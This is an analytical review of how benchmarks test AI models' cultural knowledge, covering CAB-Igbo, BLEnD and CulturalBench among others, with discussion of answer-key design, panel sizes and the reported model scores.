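Participants gave the rating before they read the explanation, so reading about the concept couldn't inflate it. The median rating was 1, and three-quarters of the ratings were 2 or lower. When a participant who gave a low rating answered correctly, the reason was probably the explanation, general reasoning or luck rather than prior knowledge. Half the right answers were yes, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50. Participants scored 73 with a summary alone, 75 with a photograph alone, and 81 with both.

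Every group in the study got an explanation, so the results show that text and a picture together help more than either alone, but not how much any explanation adds. Someone who has never heard of a thavil, a South Indian drum, might still guess from the name and a photograph of a drum.

The models did have a condition without an explanation, which measured what they had already learned in training:

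| F1 score | No explanation | Summary | Example photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unfamiliar with the concepts | not tested | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 79 | 53 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 74 | 65 | 77 | 76 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 74 | 67 | 50 | 72 |
| XGen-MM | 69 | 53 | 80 | 79 |

The summary made all of these models worse, mainly because they answered yes too often when given it. Most models did much better with the summary when the researchers replaced the similar wrong answers with easy ones, such as an animal instead of a drink. So they could use the text to rule out something quite different, but not something similar. The people's scores come from a balanced sample of 100 questions and the models' from the full set, so small differences between the rows mean little.

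These are historical results for small open models. GPT-4o was tested only without an explanation and already scored 89, about the same as its score on a test of everyday objects.

Three native speakers per question provided the answer key, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. They also saw the Wikipedia summary and photograph, and were instructed to try not to rely on outside knowledge. If a Tamil speaker's idea of a dish differed from Wikipedia's description, the key was supposed to follow Wikipedia.

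*CROPE* separates prior familiarity with a concept from the ability to apply an explanation of it, but it still tests recognition. A participant who has just read about the noken can identify one in a photograph without knowing what it means to a Papuan family.

### Describing a thing and failing to spot it

It is harder to establish whether a model is familiar with a concept than whether a person is. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the names of 1,090 cultural concepts and asked for short definitions, then showed them pictures and asked for the names. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, defined 90.5 percent of the concepts correctly but scored 44.6 out of 100 on the pictures. The reference answers came from English Wikipedia rather than a human panel.

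Models were more likely to recognise a concept if they could define it. GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0 percent of the concepts it could define and 18.8 percent of those it could not. Both figures are below its overall 44.6 percent, so the researchers must have scored or averaged them differently. The correlation between defining and recognising was weak, at 0.18, and no stronger in larger models.

The researchers also altered three smaller models to give the right name for pictures they had misnamed. This usually corrected the name but did not connect the picture to the model's other knowledge, so the models seldom became better at answering factual questions about the thing shown. In a sample of questions that required knowledge beyond the name, 77 to 88 percent of answers stayed the same.

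### Choosing an answer and explaining it

A test of interpretation has to include questions about what things mean. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for the Igbo of southern Nigeria, whose language has about 30 million speakers. CAB-Igbo, its benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models), has 296 questions on kinship, religion and festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. Another is what lesson a proverb teaches about a child who hangs his bag as high as his hand can reach.

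Each question has a multiple-choice form with four options and an open form, in which the model must explain its answer in two to four sentences. Each wrong option represents a specific misunderstanding. According to one proverb, people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. In one wrong option, everyone receives an equal individual portion regardless of their place in the family, so a model that picks it is probably reading Western individualism into the proverb. Other wrong options substitute Yoruba, Hausa or vaguely "African" customs.

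An Igbo linguist who is a native speaker rated the open answers from 0 to 2 on four scales:

- epistemic fidelity: whether the answer is accurate and specific to the culture
- representational richness: how much depth and nuance it has
- linguistic quality: whether it is fluent and grammatical
- pragmatic proficiency: whether it suits the context.

The linguist rated 1,415 answers from eight models. The answers covered 59 of the questions, which each model answered in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and wholly in Igbo.

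| | Multiple choice correct | Open answers fully accurate | Linguistic quality (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% | 2.00 |

No other model gave fully accurate explanations more than 4.5 percent of the time. Both models in the table are old, and Uzor and colleagues tested none of the leading models of 2026.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by matching patterns, without understanding the concepts. Their best evidence comes from a small model, Llama 3 8B Lite. It chose the right option for about 97 percent of the English questions, but its 59 English explanations scored a total of 1 out of a possible 118 points for accuracy. Changing the order of the options also significantly lowered the scores of four models, including both in the table, which shouldn't happen if a model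 has learned the answer. The wrong options may have been too easy to rule out, since a model can reject an answer that looks Western without having learned the Igbo one. Showing models the options without the question would test this.

The size of the gap is less certain. People also find it harder to recall and explain a custom than to pick it from a list, and no Igbo speakers took the test for comparison. The linguist also seems to have graded very strictly. The rubric gives 1 point for an answer that is "partially accurate or surface-level", but judging by the published averages, only 3 of GPT-4o mini's 177 answers and 2 of Gemini's received it for accuracy. The linguist marked nearly all the others fully right or completely wrong, which is surprising for explanations several sentences long.

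The linguist also made fewer than four separate judgements of each answer, since accuracy and richness always received the same score. Uzor and colleagues reply that an elaborate account of a false premise has no real depth. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why no answer was accurate but brief. The average scores for pragmatic proficiency are close to what they would be if every fluent wrong answer got 1 and every fluent right answer got 2. In effect, the linguist may have judged only whether an answer was fluent and whether it was right.

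Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the other models' answers an average accuracy rating of 0.57, while the linguist gave them 0.05. Their accuracy ratings barely agreed beyond chance (a weighted kappa of 0.11), but their ratings of linguistic quality agreed closely (0.83). Uzor and colleagues attribute the disagreement over accuracy to the AI judge being lenient. That is plausible, since Gemini did poorly on the questions itself, but with only one human rater we can't tell how much of the difference came from the linguist being harsh.

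A gap between the two formats also appears outside cultural testing. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five closed models on long recordings, asking each question in both multiple-choice and open form. Models passed both versions in 21 percent of cases, only the multiple-choice version in 19 percent, only the open version in 6 percent and neither in 15 percent. In the remaining cases, the open answers were partly right. Excluding those cases, models failed the open version of almost half the questions they had got right in multiple choice. This supports the general finding, though the gap is far smaller than in the Igbo results.

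Using several scales helped separate knowledge from fluency. When the questions changed from English to Igbo, the accuracy of the explanations did not fall significantly for six of the eight models, while linguistic quality fell for five. Most models explained Igbo customs badly in English too, so translation was evidently not the main problem. But their accuracy in English was so close to zero that it had little room to fall. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average accuracy score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo.

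### Five layers of a painting

A score of 0 for accuracy does not show what an explanation lacked. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCA-BENCH*, offer a finer scheme for works of art, based on a method that the art historian Erwin Panofsky published in 1939. They illustrate it with a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms:

| Layer | What it covers | In the painting |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Colour, line, composition, what is visible | Plum blossoms |
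| Technical analysis | Medium, materials, craftsmanship | Ink wash |
| Cultural symbolism | Motifs and their meanings | Resilience against adversity |
| Historical context | Period, artist, school | The artist's place in the "Four Gentlemen" tradition |
| Philosophical aesthetics | Theories of art and cultural values | Ideas such as *qiyun shengdong*, "spirit resonance" |

The scheme would need changes for other subjects, since a kola nut, for example, has no artist or school. People may also understand a higher layer without mastering the lower ones. Someone who grew up in China may have known since childhood that plum blossoms stand for resilience, yet be unable to tell brush techniques apart.

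Specialists, most of them with doctorates, wrote 7,410 critiques covering eight artistic traditions. Yu and colleagues then had five models write critiques of 336 of the works, and measured how many of the topics on each tradition's list these critiques mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89 percent of the topics in the lower two layers and 58 percent of those in the upper three. GPT-4o covered 87 and 47 percent. For all five models, coverage was 31 to 40 percentage points lower in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

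Some of that drop would occur with any critic, because not every topic is relevant to a given painting. The specialists' own critiques covered at least 93 percent of the topics in the lower layers and 70 to 89 percent in the upper ones. The measure also relies on matching keywords, so a model can get credit for mentioning "spirit resonance" without saying where it shows in the painting, which Yu and colleagues list among the models' common failures. The models may therefore have interpreted the paintings less well than their upper-layer scores suggest.

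### Familiar or not, right or wrong

The plum blossom example also shows why familiarity and interpretation are worth testing on the same item. A researcher could ask whether someone knows the motif from Chinese painting, and then ask what it means, with resilience as the accepted answer.

| | Gives the accepted meaning | Gives another meaning or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the motif** | A person has probably learned the convention, if only as a stock phrase from school. A model has linked the motif to its meaning, but may not be able to apply that to an unusual painting. | A person may have seen many such paintings without being taught the convention, or may read them differently. A model can name the motif but lacks the meaning or fails to retrieve it. |
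| **Does not know the motif** | A person may have worked it out from blossoms on a snowy branch, or guessed. A model may have done the same, or found a clue in the wording of the question. | A person may be an outsider, or a member of the culture who has no interest in painting. A model may lack the concept, or may know it by name and not recognise it in a picture. |

People can report whether they know the motif, though they may over-claim. For a model, the researcher has to choose a test, and GPT-5.2's results show that the outcome can depend heavily on whether the test starts from the name or the picture. In the bottom right cell, the researcher can supply an explanation and test again, as *CROPE* did. An explanation would make less difference to someone in the top right cell who knows the convention and rejects it.

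An interpretation score alone can hide these differences. Suppose two models each interpret 60 of 100 motifs correctly, and each recognises 55 of those 60. The first model recognises 90 motifs in all, so it misinterprets 35 that it recognises. The second recognises only 60 and misinterprets 5 of them. Pictures labelled with the motifs' names might help the second model, but the first would need to learn what the motifs mean.

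In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) took similar measurements with newer models, asking 26 of them to explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them from anime, comics and games. They scored separately whether an explanation named the relevant characters and works and whether it gave the background needed to get the joke. For the median model, 13.0 percent of explanations had the names without the background, and 5.2 percent had the background without all the names. Only 2.2 percent had both and still missed the point. With memes, then, missing knowledge was a much more common problem than failing to combine that knowledge into a correct interpretation.

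Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a complete explanation for 60.3 percent of the memes, GPT-5.6 Sol for 40.9 percent and Claude Opus 5 for 38.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also turned the human-written explanations into the scoring checklists and was one of the two judges. Using either judge alone hardly changed the ranking, so bias in the judging is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead. The checklists could still have favoured Gemini if they divided up explanations the way it does.

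### Can a fixed answer capture a culture?

All these tests assume that someone can write down the right interpretation in advance. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, a qualitative study of 20 benchmarks. They point out that anthropologists treat culture as something people live, argue over and change. What a proverb means can depend on who says it, to whom and on what occasion. Someone might use the one about the child and his bag to encourage a small boy to do what he can, or to tell an ambitious nephew to know his limits. An answer key that records one lesson treats the meaning as a fixed property of the words, rather than something that depends on how people use them.

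CAB-Igbo illustrates the problem. Under its guidelines, question writers were to avoid regional variation that would make several answers valid, and native speakers revised or removed any question they couldn't agree on. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the customs that Igbo people disagree about. The researchers did ask models to answer as people from two states, Imo and Ebonyi, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. They acknowledge that this reveals little about the models, because the same option was correct for both states.

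AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six recurring weaknesses in benchmarks, including treating countries as cultures and stripping situations of their context. By their count, 16 benchmarks treat a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture, and 6 assume a consensus where people disagree. They picked the benchmarks by hand and do not claim the sample is typical.

The usual reply is that models cannot be compared without fixed answers. If one model discusses a funeral with a priest and another with a teenager, a difference in their ratings could come from the models or from the people. *MSQA* (2026) supports this view. It has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, each with a single answer that anyone can verify, and it lists subjective judgements and multiple valid answers among the limitations of earlier benchmarks. Even AlKhamissi and colleagues grant that surveys allow large-scale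 comparisons of populations and models, though they lose some nuance.

Comparing models requires a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of scoring them, but not a single answer to every question. Wang and colleagues compared 26 models on open explanations of jokes, accepting any wording of a joke's point that meant the same as the reference. An answer key could also list two readings of a proverb, with the share of the panel that gave each, and award full marks only to a model that gives both. This is close to what AlKhamissi and colleagues call plural ground truths, and it would still produce a ranking.

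Their other proposal would be harder to fit in. It asks researchers to watch how a model handles competing norms in an open-ended conversation, much as an ethnographer would. No two such conversations are the same, so a second team could not easily check the result. The single answers in *MSQA* are more practical for factual questions. For proverbs and rituals, however, losing some precision is better than scoring models on a consensus that the question writers created by removing the disagreements.

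### Ordinary members or experts

Someone still has to decide which readings are acceptable. *CROPE* used ordinary native speakers who had passed a short qualifying test, CAB-Igbo used a linguist, and VULCA-Bench used art historians. These judges can give different answers without any of them being wrong. An art historian can say what plum blossoms meant to the painter and his circle. Only a sample of ordinary viewers can show what the painting means to people now, and many of them may just see pretty flowers. A specialist's answer key is the wrong standard for testing whether a model understands what most people in a culture understand, because the model could lose marks for an interpretation that most of them share.

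One CAB-Igbo question is why a family buries a certain child without mourning rites. Many ordinary members could not answer it, even if they had seen it happen. The answer involves *ogbanje*, a belief system that some younger people in the cities may know only by name. An answer key based on the majority's answer could therefore reflect the panel's ignorance.

There is little evidence that experts agree more. In VULCA-Bench, Cohen's kappa between specialists was 0.80 for the lower two layers and 0.72 for the upper three, but the specialists were judging whether a critique touched on a topic, such as symbolism, not whether they accepted what it said. *MemeBench* compares interpretations more directly. Two people who had not seen the original explanations wrote their own for 150 memes, and 98 percent of the originals were fully or partly compatible with them, though "partly" may include explanations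 that differ considerably.

Expert judgements can also be tested in the same way as a model's. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to draw pictures from descriptions of museum objects written by five models and by curators. Another model then identified the culture each picture came from. For the 230 objects that curators had described, the culture was recognisable in 52 percent of pictures based on the curators' texts and 53 to 58 percent of those based on the models'. But the curators' texts pointed to a particular object 33 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 13 percent for the models'. The curators were more likely to describe the specific object, while the models described something typical of its culture. A benchmark that scored only the culture would have ranked the curators last. The results depend partly on the image generator and on the recognition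 model, which identified the correct culture for only 53 percent of the original photographs.

AlKhamissi and colleagues want both kinds of judge, with social scientists helping to lead every stage of the work and affected communities helping to define success. A study could test directly how much the choice matters by having members and specialists rate the same explanations without seeing each other's scores, and publishing the two sets separately. None of these studies did this. Uzor and colleagues plan a smaller step. Two people will rate 100 to 200 items to find out how far the low accuracy scores were due to their one linguist.

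## Five residents per question: the BLEnD benchmark

BLEnD is a test of everyday knowledge that takes its answers from residents rather than specialists. To build it, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions 500 questions, in 13 languages. The questions cover food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure, with examples such as what street food people like and what a family does with a child at the weekend. Five residents answered each question in their own words, and their responses became the answer key.

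### How one question got its key

One of the 500 questions is about common food in school cafeterias. The team had at least two people from each place write 10 to 15 questions on every topic. The writers had to avoid yes-or-no questions, questions about plain facts and questions that invite stereotypes, such as who looks after the children at home. The team then removed duplicates and anything that applied to only one country, and turned the rest into templates with a blank for the country's name. Every panel therefore answered the same questions, which makes countries easier to compare. But the filter also excluded customs found in only one place, so it would have removed a question about surströmming.

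Native speakers translated the templates, so the South Korean panel read the cafeteria question in Korean, with South Korea in the blank. Panellists had to be native speakers who had lived in the place for more than half their lives, although three of the five North Koreans had not. Each person typed a short answer, or up to three if one was not enough, without a search engine or an AI system. One or two people per country then removed answers based on a misreading of the question, grouped different wordings of the same answer ("go to bed" and "sleep") and translated everything into English. In the South Korean key, kimchi has four votes and rice has three, which adds up to more than five because people could give several answers.

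Across the whole benchmark, the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of 5, ranging from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. So about two panellists in five did not give the top answer, even though they could give three answers each. This is limited evidence of disagreement, because panellists wrote what came to mind first and may accept many other answers. For example, a South Korean who wrote only "rice" would probably agree that schools also serve kimchi.

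### Any panellist's answer counts

A model gets a question right if its reply contains any answer in the key, however few votes that answer received. Software first reduces words to their basic forms so that a plural can match a singular. A model's score for a country is the percentage of questions it gets right, averaged over two prompts, one of which tells it to act as a local.

This rule allows for variation within a country, whereas a majority threshold would discard the less common answers. But five people cannot list every answer that many residents would give. If 20 percent of residents would name a certain dish, the probability that all five panellists leave it out is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A model that names the dish then gets no credit unless its reply also includes an answer the panel listed.

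| Share of residents who would give the answer | Chance it is missing from a five-person key | Chance it is missing from a twenty-person key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% |

The bottom row also implies the opposite error, because an answer that only one resident in twenty would give has a 23 percent chance of entering a five-person key, and it then earns full marks. These figures assume the panel is a random sample, but Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists came from the same locality, which makes the key more likely to miss an answer common elsewhere in the country.

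The US key also averages more different answers per question than the Ethiopian key (4.4 versus 2.6), so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This probably explains only a little of the difference in scores. GPT-4, the best model in the study overall, scored 81 percent on South Korea, whose key averages 2.8 answers per question, and 49 percent on Assam in India, whose key averages 4.7.

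The researchers had local reviewers grade 120 of GPT-4's rejected answers for each place. An answer earned full credit if it fitted the general population and half credit if it made sense only in some circumstances. The British answers earned 83 percent of the possible credit and the Ethiopian ones 28 percent, so most of GPT-4's supposed mistakes about Britain were acceptable answers missing from the answer key. If the samples were typical, crediting all the rejected answers at the same rates would raise GPT-4's score from 83 to about 97 percent for Britain and from 26 to about 47 percent for Ethiopia. The gap between the two would shrink only from 57 points to about 50.

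That estimate may be generous to the model. The reviewers did not check the answers marked correct under the key, and some of these may have matched one panellist's unusual reply. They also saw GPT-4's answer before judging it, which may have made them lenient.

### What happens to "I don't know"

Panellists could also say that a question did not apply to their culture, that it had no specific answer, or that they did not know. The team discarded each "I don't know" and asked someone else, until it had five answers or more than five people had said they did not know. When scoring models on short answers, the team ignored any question that three or more panellists could not answer. The published percentages imply that about 25 of the 500 questions went unscored for South Korea and about 45 for Northern Nigeria.

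Replacing people who don't know an answer hides how familiar a thing is, though the researchers' choice is understandable because an answer key needs answers. Suppose the first five people asked can all name a dish for one holiday, while for another holiday the team has to ask ten people to find five who can. Both keys end up with five people's answers and look equally well supported, although only half of those asked knew the second dish. In a study of familiarity, that difference would be the main result.

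In eight of the 16 places, the team recruited panellists directly because Prolific had too few. Each of those panels had exactly five members, so nobody could fill in for a panellist who didn't know an answer. For the most popular indoor sport in Ethiopia, the published key shows three "I don't know" responses and one vote for boxing, so the question does not count. Perhaps no indoor sport is especially popular there, but a well-informed model that said so would get no credit.

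In regions where nobody could be replaced, each "I don't know" left one fewer person answering the question. Northern Nigeria averaged 1.91 of these responses per question, which left about three of the five residents. With three people answering, there is a 51 percent chance that the answer key omits an answer that 20 percent of residents would give.

The average across all 16 places was 1.01, and the lowest was 0.42, in South Korea. Nigeria's higher figure may reflect the panel or the questions, so it doesn't show that Nigerians know less about their own culture than South Koreans do. Both figures come from panels of five, and one cautious person who always answers "I don't know" would add 1.0 to the average. The questions may also have suited Nigerian life poorly. Most came from writers in other countries, and the Nigerian rate was highest for holidays and leisure (2.48) and sport (2.16).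 Myung and colleagues suggest that some of the sports and holidays in the questions are little known in certain places.

The missing answers also make the agreement figures harder to interpret. Northern Nigeria's top answers averaged 2.78 votes, the fewest of any place, but only about 3.1 people answered each question. Its low vote count therefore reflects missing answers as well as different ones. The top answers won roughly 90 percent of the votes there, compared with 76 percent in South Korea. This doesn't prove that the Nigerians agreed more, because small groups reach high percentages more easily, and one person always agrees with themselves.

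Panellists also had a reason to guess. Their instructions warned that overusing "I don't know" could get their work rejected, which on Prolific normally means no payment. Without foils, the researchers could not tell how often people made up an answer. The true rate of ignorance may therefore be higher than the recorded one.

The published files still record how many people chose each kind of non-answer for every question. Anyone reusing BLEnD could report those counts beside a model's score, and could also test whether a model can predict which questions residents will struggle to answer.

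### The 2024 scores

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models on the short questions in each place's language. The models averaged 79 percent for the United States, 69 for Spain, 51 for Iran, 21 for Northern Nigeria and 12 for Ethiopia. The table gives GPT-4's results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| GPT-4 on questions about | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
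|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83% | 83% | 93% |
| Spain | 79% | 68% | 92% |
| South Korea | 81% | 70% | 88% |
| North Korea | 49% | 47% | 79% |
| Northern Nigeria | 46% | 38% | 76% |
| Ethiopia | 26% | 46% | 67% |

The multiple-choice version is easier because a model only has to pick the panel's most popular answer from four options, and most of the wrong options are popular answers from other countries. The researchers also removed questions on which every answer had a single vote, because those had no typical answer. Even so, much the same countries were hard for models in both versions. The models' average scores by country on the English short answers and on multiple choice had a correlation of 0.98.

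GPT-4's mistakes often seem to reflect what a place is famous for rather than how people there live. It answered most questions about Ethiopian food with injera, and reviewers classed 48 percent of the rejected Ethiopian answers as stereotypical. When asked about food for Valentine's Day in West Java, it named a traditional local sweet, although people there exchange chocolate.

### Newer models and new panels

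*SemEval-2026 Task 7* extended BLEnD to 17 more combinations of language and place, again with at least five residents each. On the new short questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, averaged 59.5 percent with a simple prompt. The highest-ranked team averaged the same using the newer GPT-5.2 and a searchable collection of cultural information. In multiple choice, the best team scored 94.8 percent and GPT-4.1 92.7. These are the most recent results for the extended test, but they exclude the leading models of late 2026.

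On BLEnD's original questions, the same top team scored 97.8 percent for Ethiopia in Amharic and 100 percent for China in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 scored 35 and 74 percent. The organisers think some newer models may have trained on BLEnD's answers, which have been public since 2024. The team's searchable collection could also have contained them. Either explanation is more plausible than the system knowing Ethiopian life well enough to score 97.8 percent. In Ethiopia, the most popular answer averaged only 3.09 votes out of 5, so another Ethiopian who had never seen the answer key would probably not match it 98 percent of the time.

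Like the Goodreads study, BLEnD and its extension have no human score for comparison. Researchers could get one by scoring each panellist against the other four. GPT-4.1's 59.5 would be close to local knowledge if residents averaged 65 percent, but far below it if they averaged 90.

The method of matching answers also lowers scores, because it compares words rather than meanings and can fail a correct answer in an unexpected form. The organisers chose it because similar answers can be culturally different. Someone who has a croissant for breakfast, for example, is not simply having bread. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they scored it 18 points higher than the automatic method did. The difference can be smaller. In *TARAZ* (2026), which rescored BLEnD's Persian questions, a small Persian model called Maral-7B rose only from 18.9 percent with exact matching to 22.2 percent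 with a measure based on meaning.

In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) turned 313 of the templates into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The first names a region and asks for the food, sport or object. The second names the thing and asks for the region, and the third does the same with a picture in place of the name. GPT-4o did best of the 12 models, answering 70, 63 and 92 percent of the three kinds correctly. It answered both the second and third versions correctly for only 61 percent of the items.

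The high picture scores are weak evidence of cultural knowledge. An image generator drew each picture from a prompt that included the region, so the clothes or buildings in the background may reveal the answer. Tan and colleagues warn that picture questions alone can be misleading. Their benchmark also inherits the gaps in BLEnD's panels. Northern Nigeria has the fewest questions, 998 out of 21,782, partly because its panellists often said they did not know.

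### The language of the question or knowledge of the country?

A model may fail a question in Amharic because it processes Amharic poorly or because it lacks information about Ethiopia. GPT-4 seems to have had both problems. Asking the questions in English instead of Amharic raised its score on Ethiopia by 20 points, but that was still 37 points below its score on the United States.

Another way to separate the two causes is to compare places that share a language. In Korean, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. In Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65 percent on Singapore and 39 percent on Sri Lanka. Poor Korean or Tamil cannot explain most of these gaps, although dialect has some effect. Reviewers marked 18 percent of GPT-4's rejected North Korean answers as unnatural because they used South Korean wording. The answer keys might also explain part of the gaps, since different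 people wrote each one.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, avoided that last problem by using official statistics instead of a panel. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages (Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin) wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, such as the national fertility rate. The team translated them into English and found matching answers for the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight models answered every question in all five languages and about all three countries. The averages for English and Yorùbá show the pattern:

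| Question asked in | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yorùbá | 11% | 28% | 27% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on Britain and the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores on Nigeria by only 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. This is convincing for Nigerian statistics, but the 9 points are a poor measure of how much language matters in general, because scores that are already low in English have little room to fall. On British and American facts, the same switch lowered scores by 22 to 24 points.

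The team also asked questions in the Nigerian languages while requesting answers in English. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so difficulty expressing the answer does not by itself explain the models' errors. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models misunderstood the questions, and the drop on British and American facts suggests that some did. The strongest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered questions about Britain and America nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, but each scored only 28 percent when asked about Nigeria in English.

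The choice of source may explain part of the Nigerian deficit. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey whose final report appeared in 2025, so a model that had not learned that report's contents would miss most of them. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions were about that census.

Questions about national statistics are also very different from questions about school lunches. *Afri-MCQA*, a test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that language was the larger obstacle. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the contrast to everyday culture being well covered online while official statistics are not. In a further test in English on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 answered 96 percent of culture questions correctly but only 26 percent of statistical ones. However, they describe the facts it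 knew as prominent ones, such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so the culture score doesn't show that it knows what children in those countries eat at school.

The extended BLEnD questions are closer to everyday life, and GPT-4.1's results on them also suggest that knowledge of the country matters more than the language of the question. With every question in English, its scores ranged from 43 percent for Morocco to 85 percent for Singapore, a difference of 42 points. Changing the language for the same place never changed its score by more than 20 points. The largest changes were for Singapore, where it scored 65 percent in Tamil and 85 percent in English, and for Ireland, where it scored 41 percent in Irish and 60 percent in English. For France and Japan, it scored more than 10 points higher in the local language. The comparison between countries is not quite fair to Morocco, because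 its English answer key is a translation from Arabic, while the Singaporeans answered in English. For Morocco, a model therefore has to match the translator's choice of words as well as the panel's answer.

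## Keeping only questions the panel agrees on: CulturalBench

BLEnD gives a model credit for matching any panellist. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a question only if at least four of five panellists from the place concerned chose the same option. It started with more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions, all in English, and kept 1,696.

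### Writing questions to fool a chatbot

The questions came from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A writer thought of a custom from their own life, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned it into a four-option question that the writer could edit. The writer then tried the question on a chatbot and revised it to make it harder, with tips from the platform such as phrasing it in the negative.

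This method allows questions about customs found in only one country, which BLEnD's shared templates excluded. But it also gives each country a different test. In the 2024 draft by Chiu and colleagues, food accounted for 15 of 35 Italian questions and religion for 19 of 58 South African ones. Canada had only 7 questions, so one mistake would change a model's Canadian score by 14 points. In the published version, models did worst on North Africa, South America and the Middle East, but those low scores may partly reflect what the writers there chose to ask. And because writers were looking for a chatbot's weak spots, the scores don't measure how often models get ordinary cultural questions wrong.

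### Several answers, no answer, no knowledge

The five verifiers for each place came from Prolific. The two main criteria were nationality and where a person had mostly lived before turning 18, so someone who had emigrated years earlier could qualify.

Verifiers could tick more than one option, because some questions, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, have more than one right answer. They could also say that no option was correct or that they did not know. Neither reply counts towards the four votes a question needs, so two such replies are enough to remove it. The BLEnD team, by contrast, tried to replace panellists who did not know an answer.

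The rule therefore removes both questions that people disagree on and questions that many people cannot answer. If only 60 percent of people in a country know a custom, a question about it will usually fail, even if everyone who knows it gives the same answer.

### What four votes out of five let through

If 80 percent of a population would tick an option and the five verifiers are a random sample, the chance that all five tick it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 41 percent. The option therefore gets at least four votes about 74 percent of the time. For any share p, this probability is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p).

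| Share of the population who would tick the option | Chance it gets at least four votes | Average share of verifiers who ticked it, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 83% |
| 60% | 34% | 85% |
| 80% | 74% | 89% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% |

An answer that six in ten residents would give fails the filter about two times in three, so the filter removes a lot of real variation, but it also lets some through. If writers submit 100 questions with a 90 percent answer and 100 with a 60 percent answer, about 92 and 34 of them survive, so more than a quarter of the finished test consists of questions with a 60 percent answer. These questions are hard to spot afterwards because they passed only when the five verifiers happened to agree more than residents generally do. As the last column shows, their votes look almost as one-sided as those for answers that nearly everyone would give.

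The rule can also keep questions on which a country is divided. If people are split evenly between two answers and each verifier picks one, the question still passes 38 percent of the time, and the answer marked correct is a matter of luck.

A similar problem arises when two options are both right. Suppose 80 percent of people would tick each one, independently of the other. Both get at least four votes 54 percent of the time, but in 39 percent of cases only one does, and the answer key then marks the other right answer as wrong.

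A larger panel would be much better at separating answers with broad support from those with weaker support. If 16 of 20 verifiers had to agree, which keeps the 80 percent threshold, an answer that 60 percent of people accept would pass only 5 percent of the time, while one that 90 percent accept would pass 96 percent. But Chiu and colleagues found fewer than 30 active participants on Prolific from places such as Bangladesh.

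### The easy and hard versions

The same questions make up two tests. The easy version is multiple choice, where guessing would score 25 percent. In the hard version, the model sees one option at a time and labels it true or false. It gets credit only if it labels all four options correctly, so guessing would score 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. When the study came out, the best model scored 89.6 percent on the easy version and about 61 percent on the hard one. The reported human score was 92.4 percent.

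Part of the drop from 89.6 to 61 comes from requiring the model to judge all four options correctly. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all four right on only 61 percent of questions. So the lower score does not prove that the model had been guessing in the easy version.

Some options can also be judged only by comparison with the others. One sample question asks for a popular way for South Africans to relax in both summer and winter, and the options include "going for a braai" (a South African barbecue) and "hosting a backyard barbecue". The draft prints this question in its single-answer form, so only one of the two can be marked correct, presumably the braai. Someone choosing from the full list can see that "braai" is the better answer. A model shown only the barbecue option could reasonably call it true, and would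 then get the whole question wrong.

### Answering without reading the question

Chiu and colleagues had a better argument for distrusting the easy version. They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They scored 40.4 percent by ignoring each question and picking the option whose list was closest to that of the country's name.

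One sample question is what Bengali men traditionally wear on Eid, a Muslim festival. The options are a kurta pajama, a suit and tie, a T-shirt and jeans, and a sports team's kit. Anyone who connects the word "kurta" with South Asia can answer it without knowing anything about Eid.

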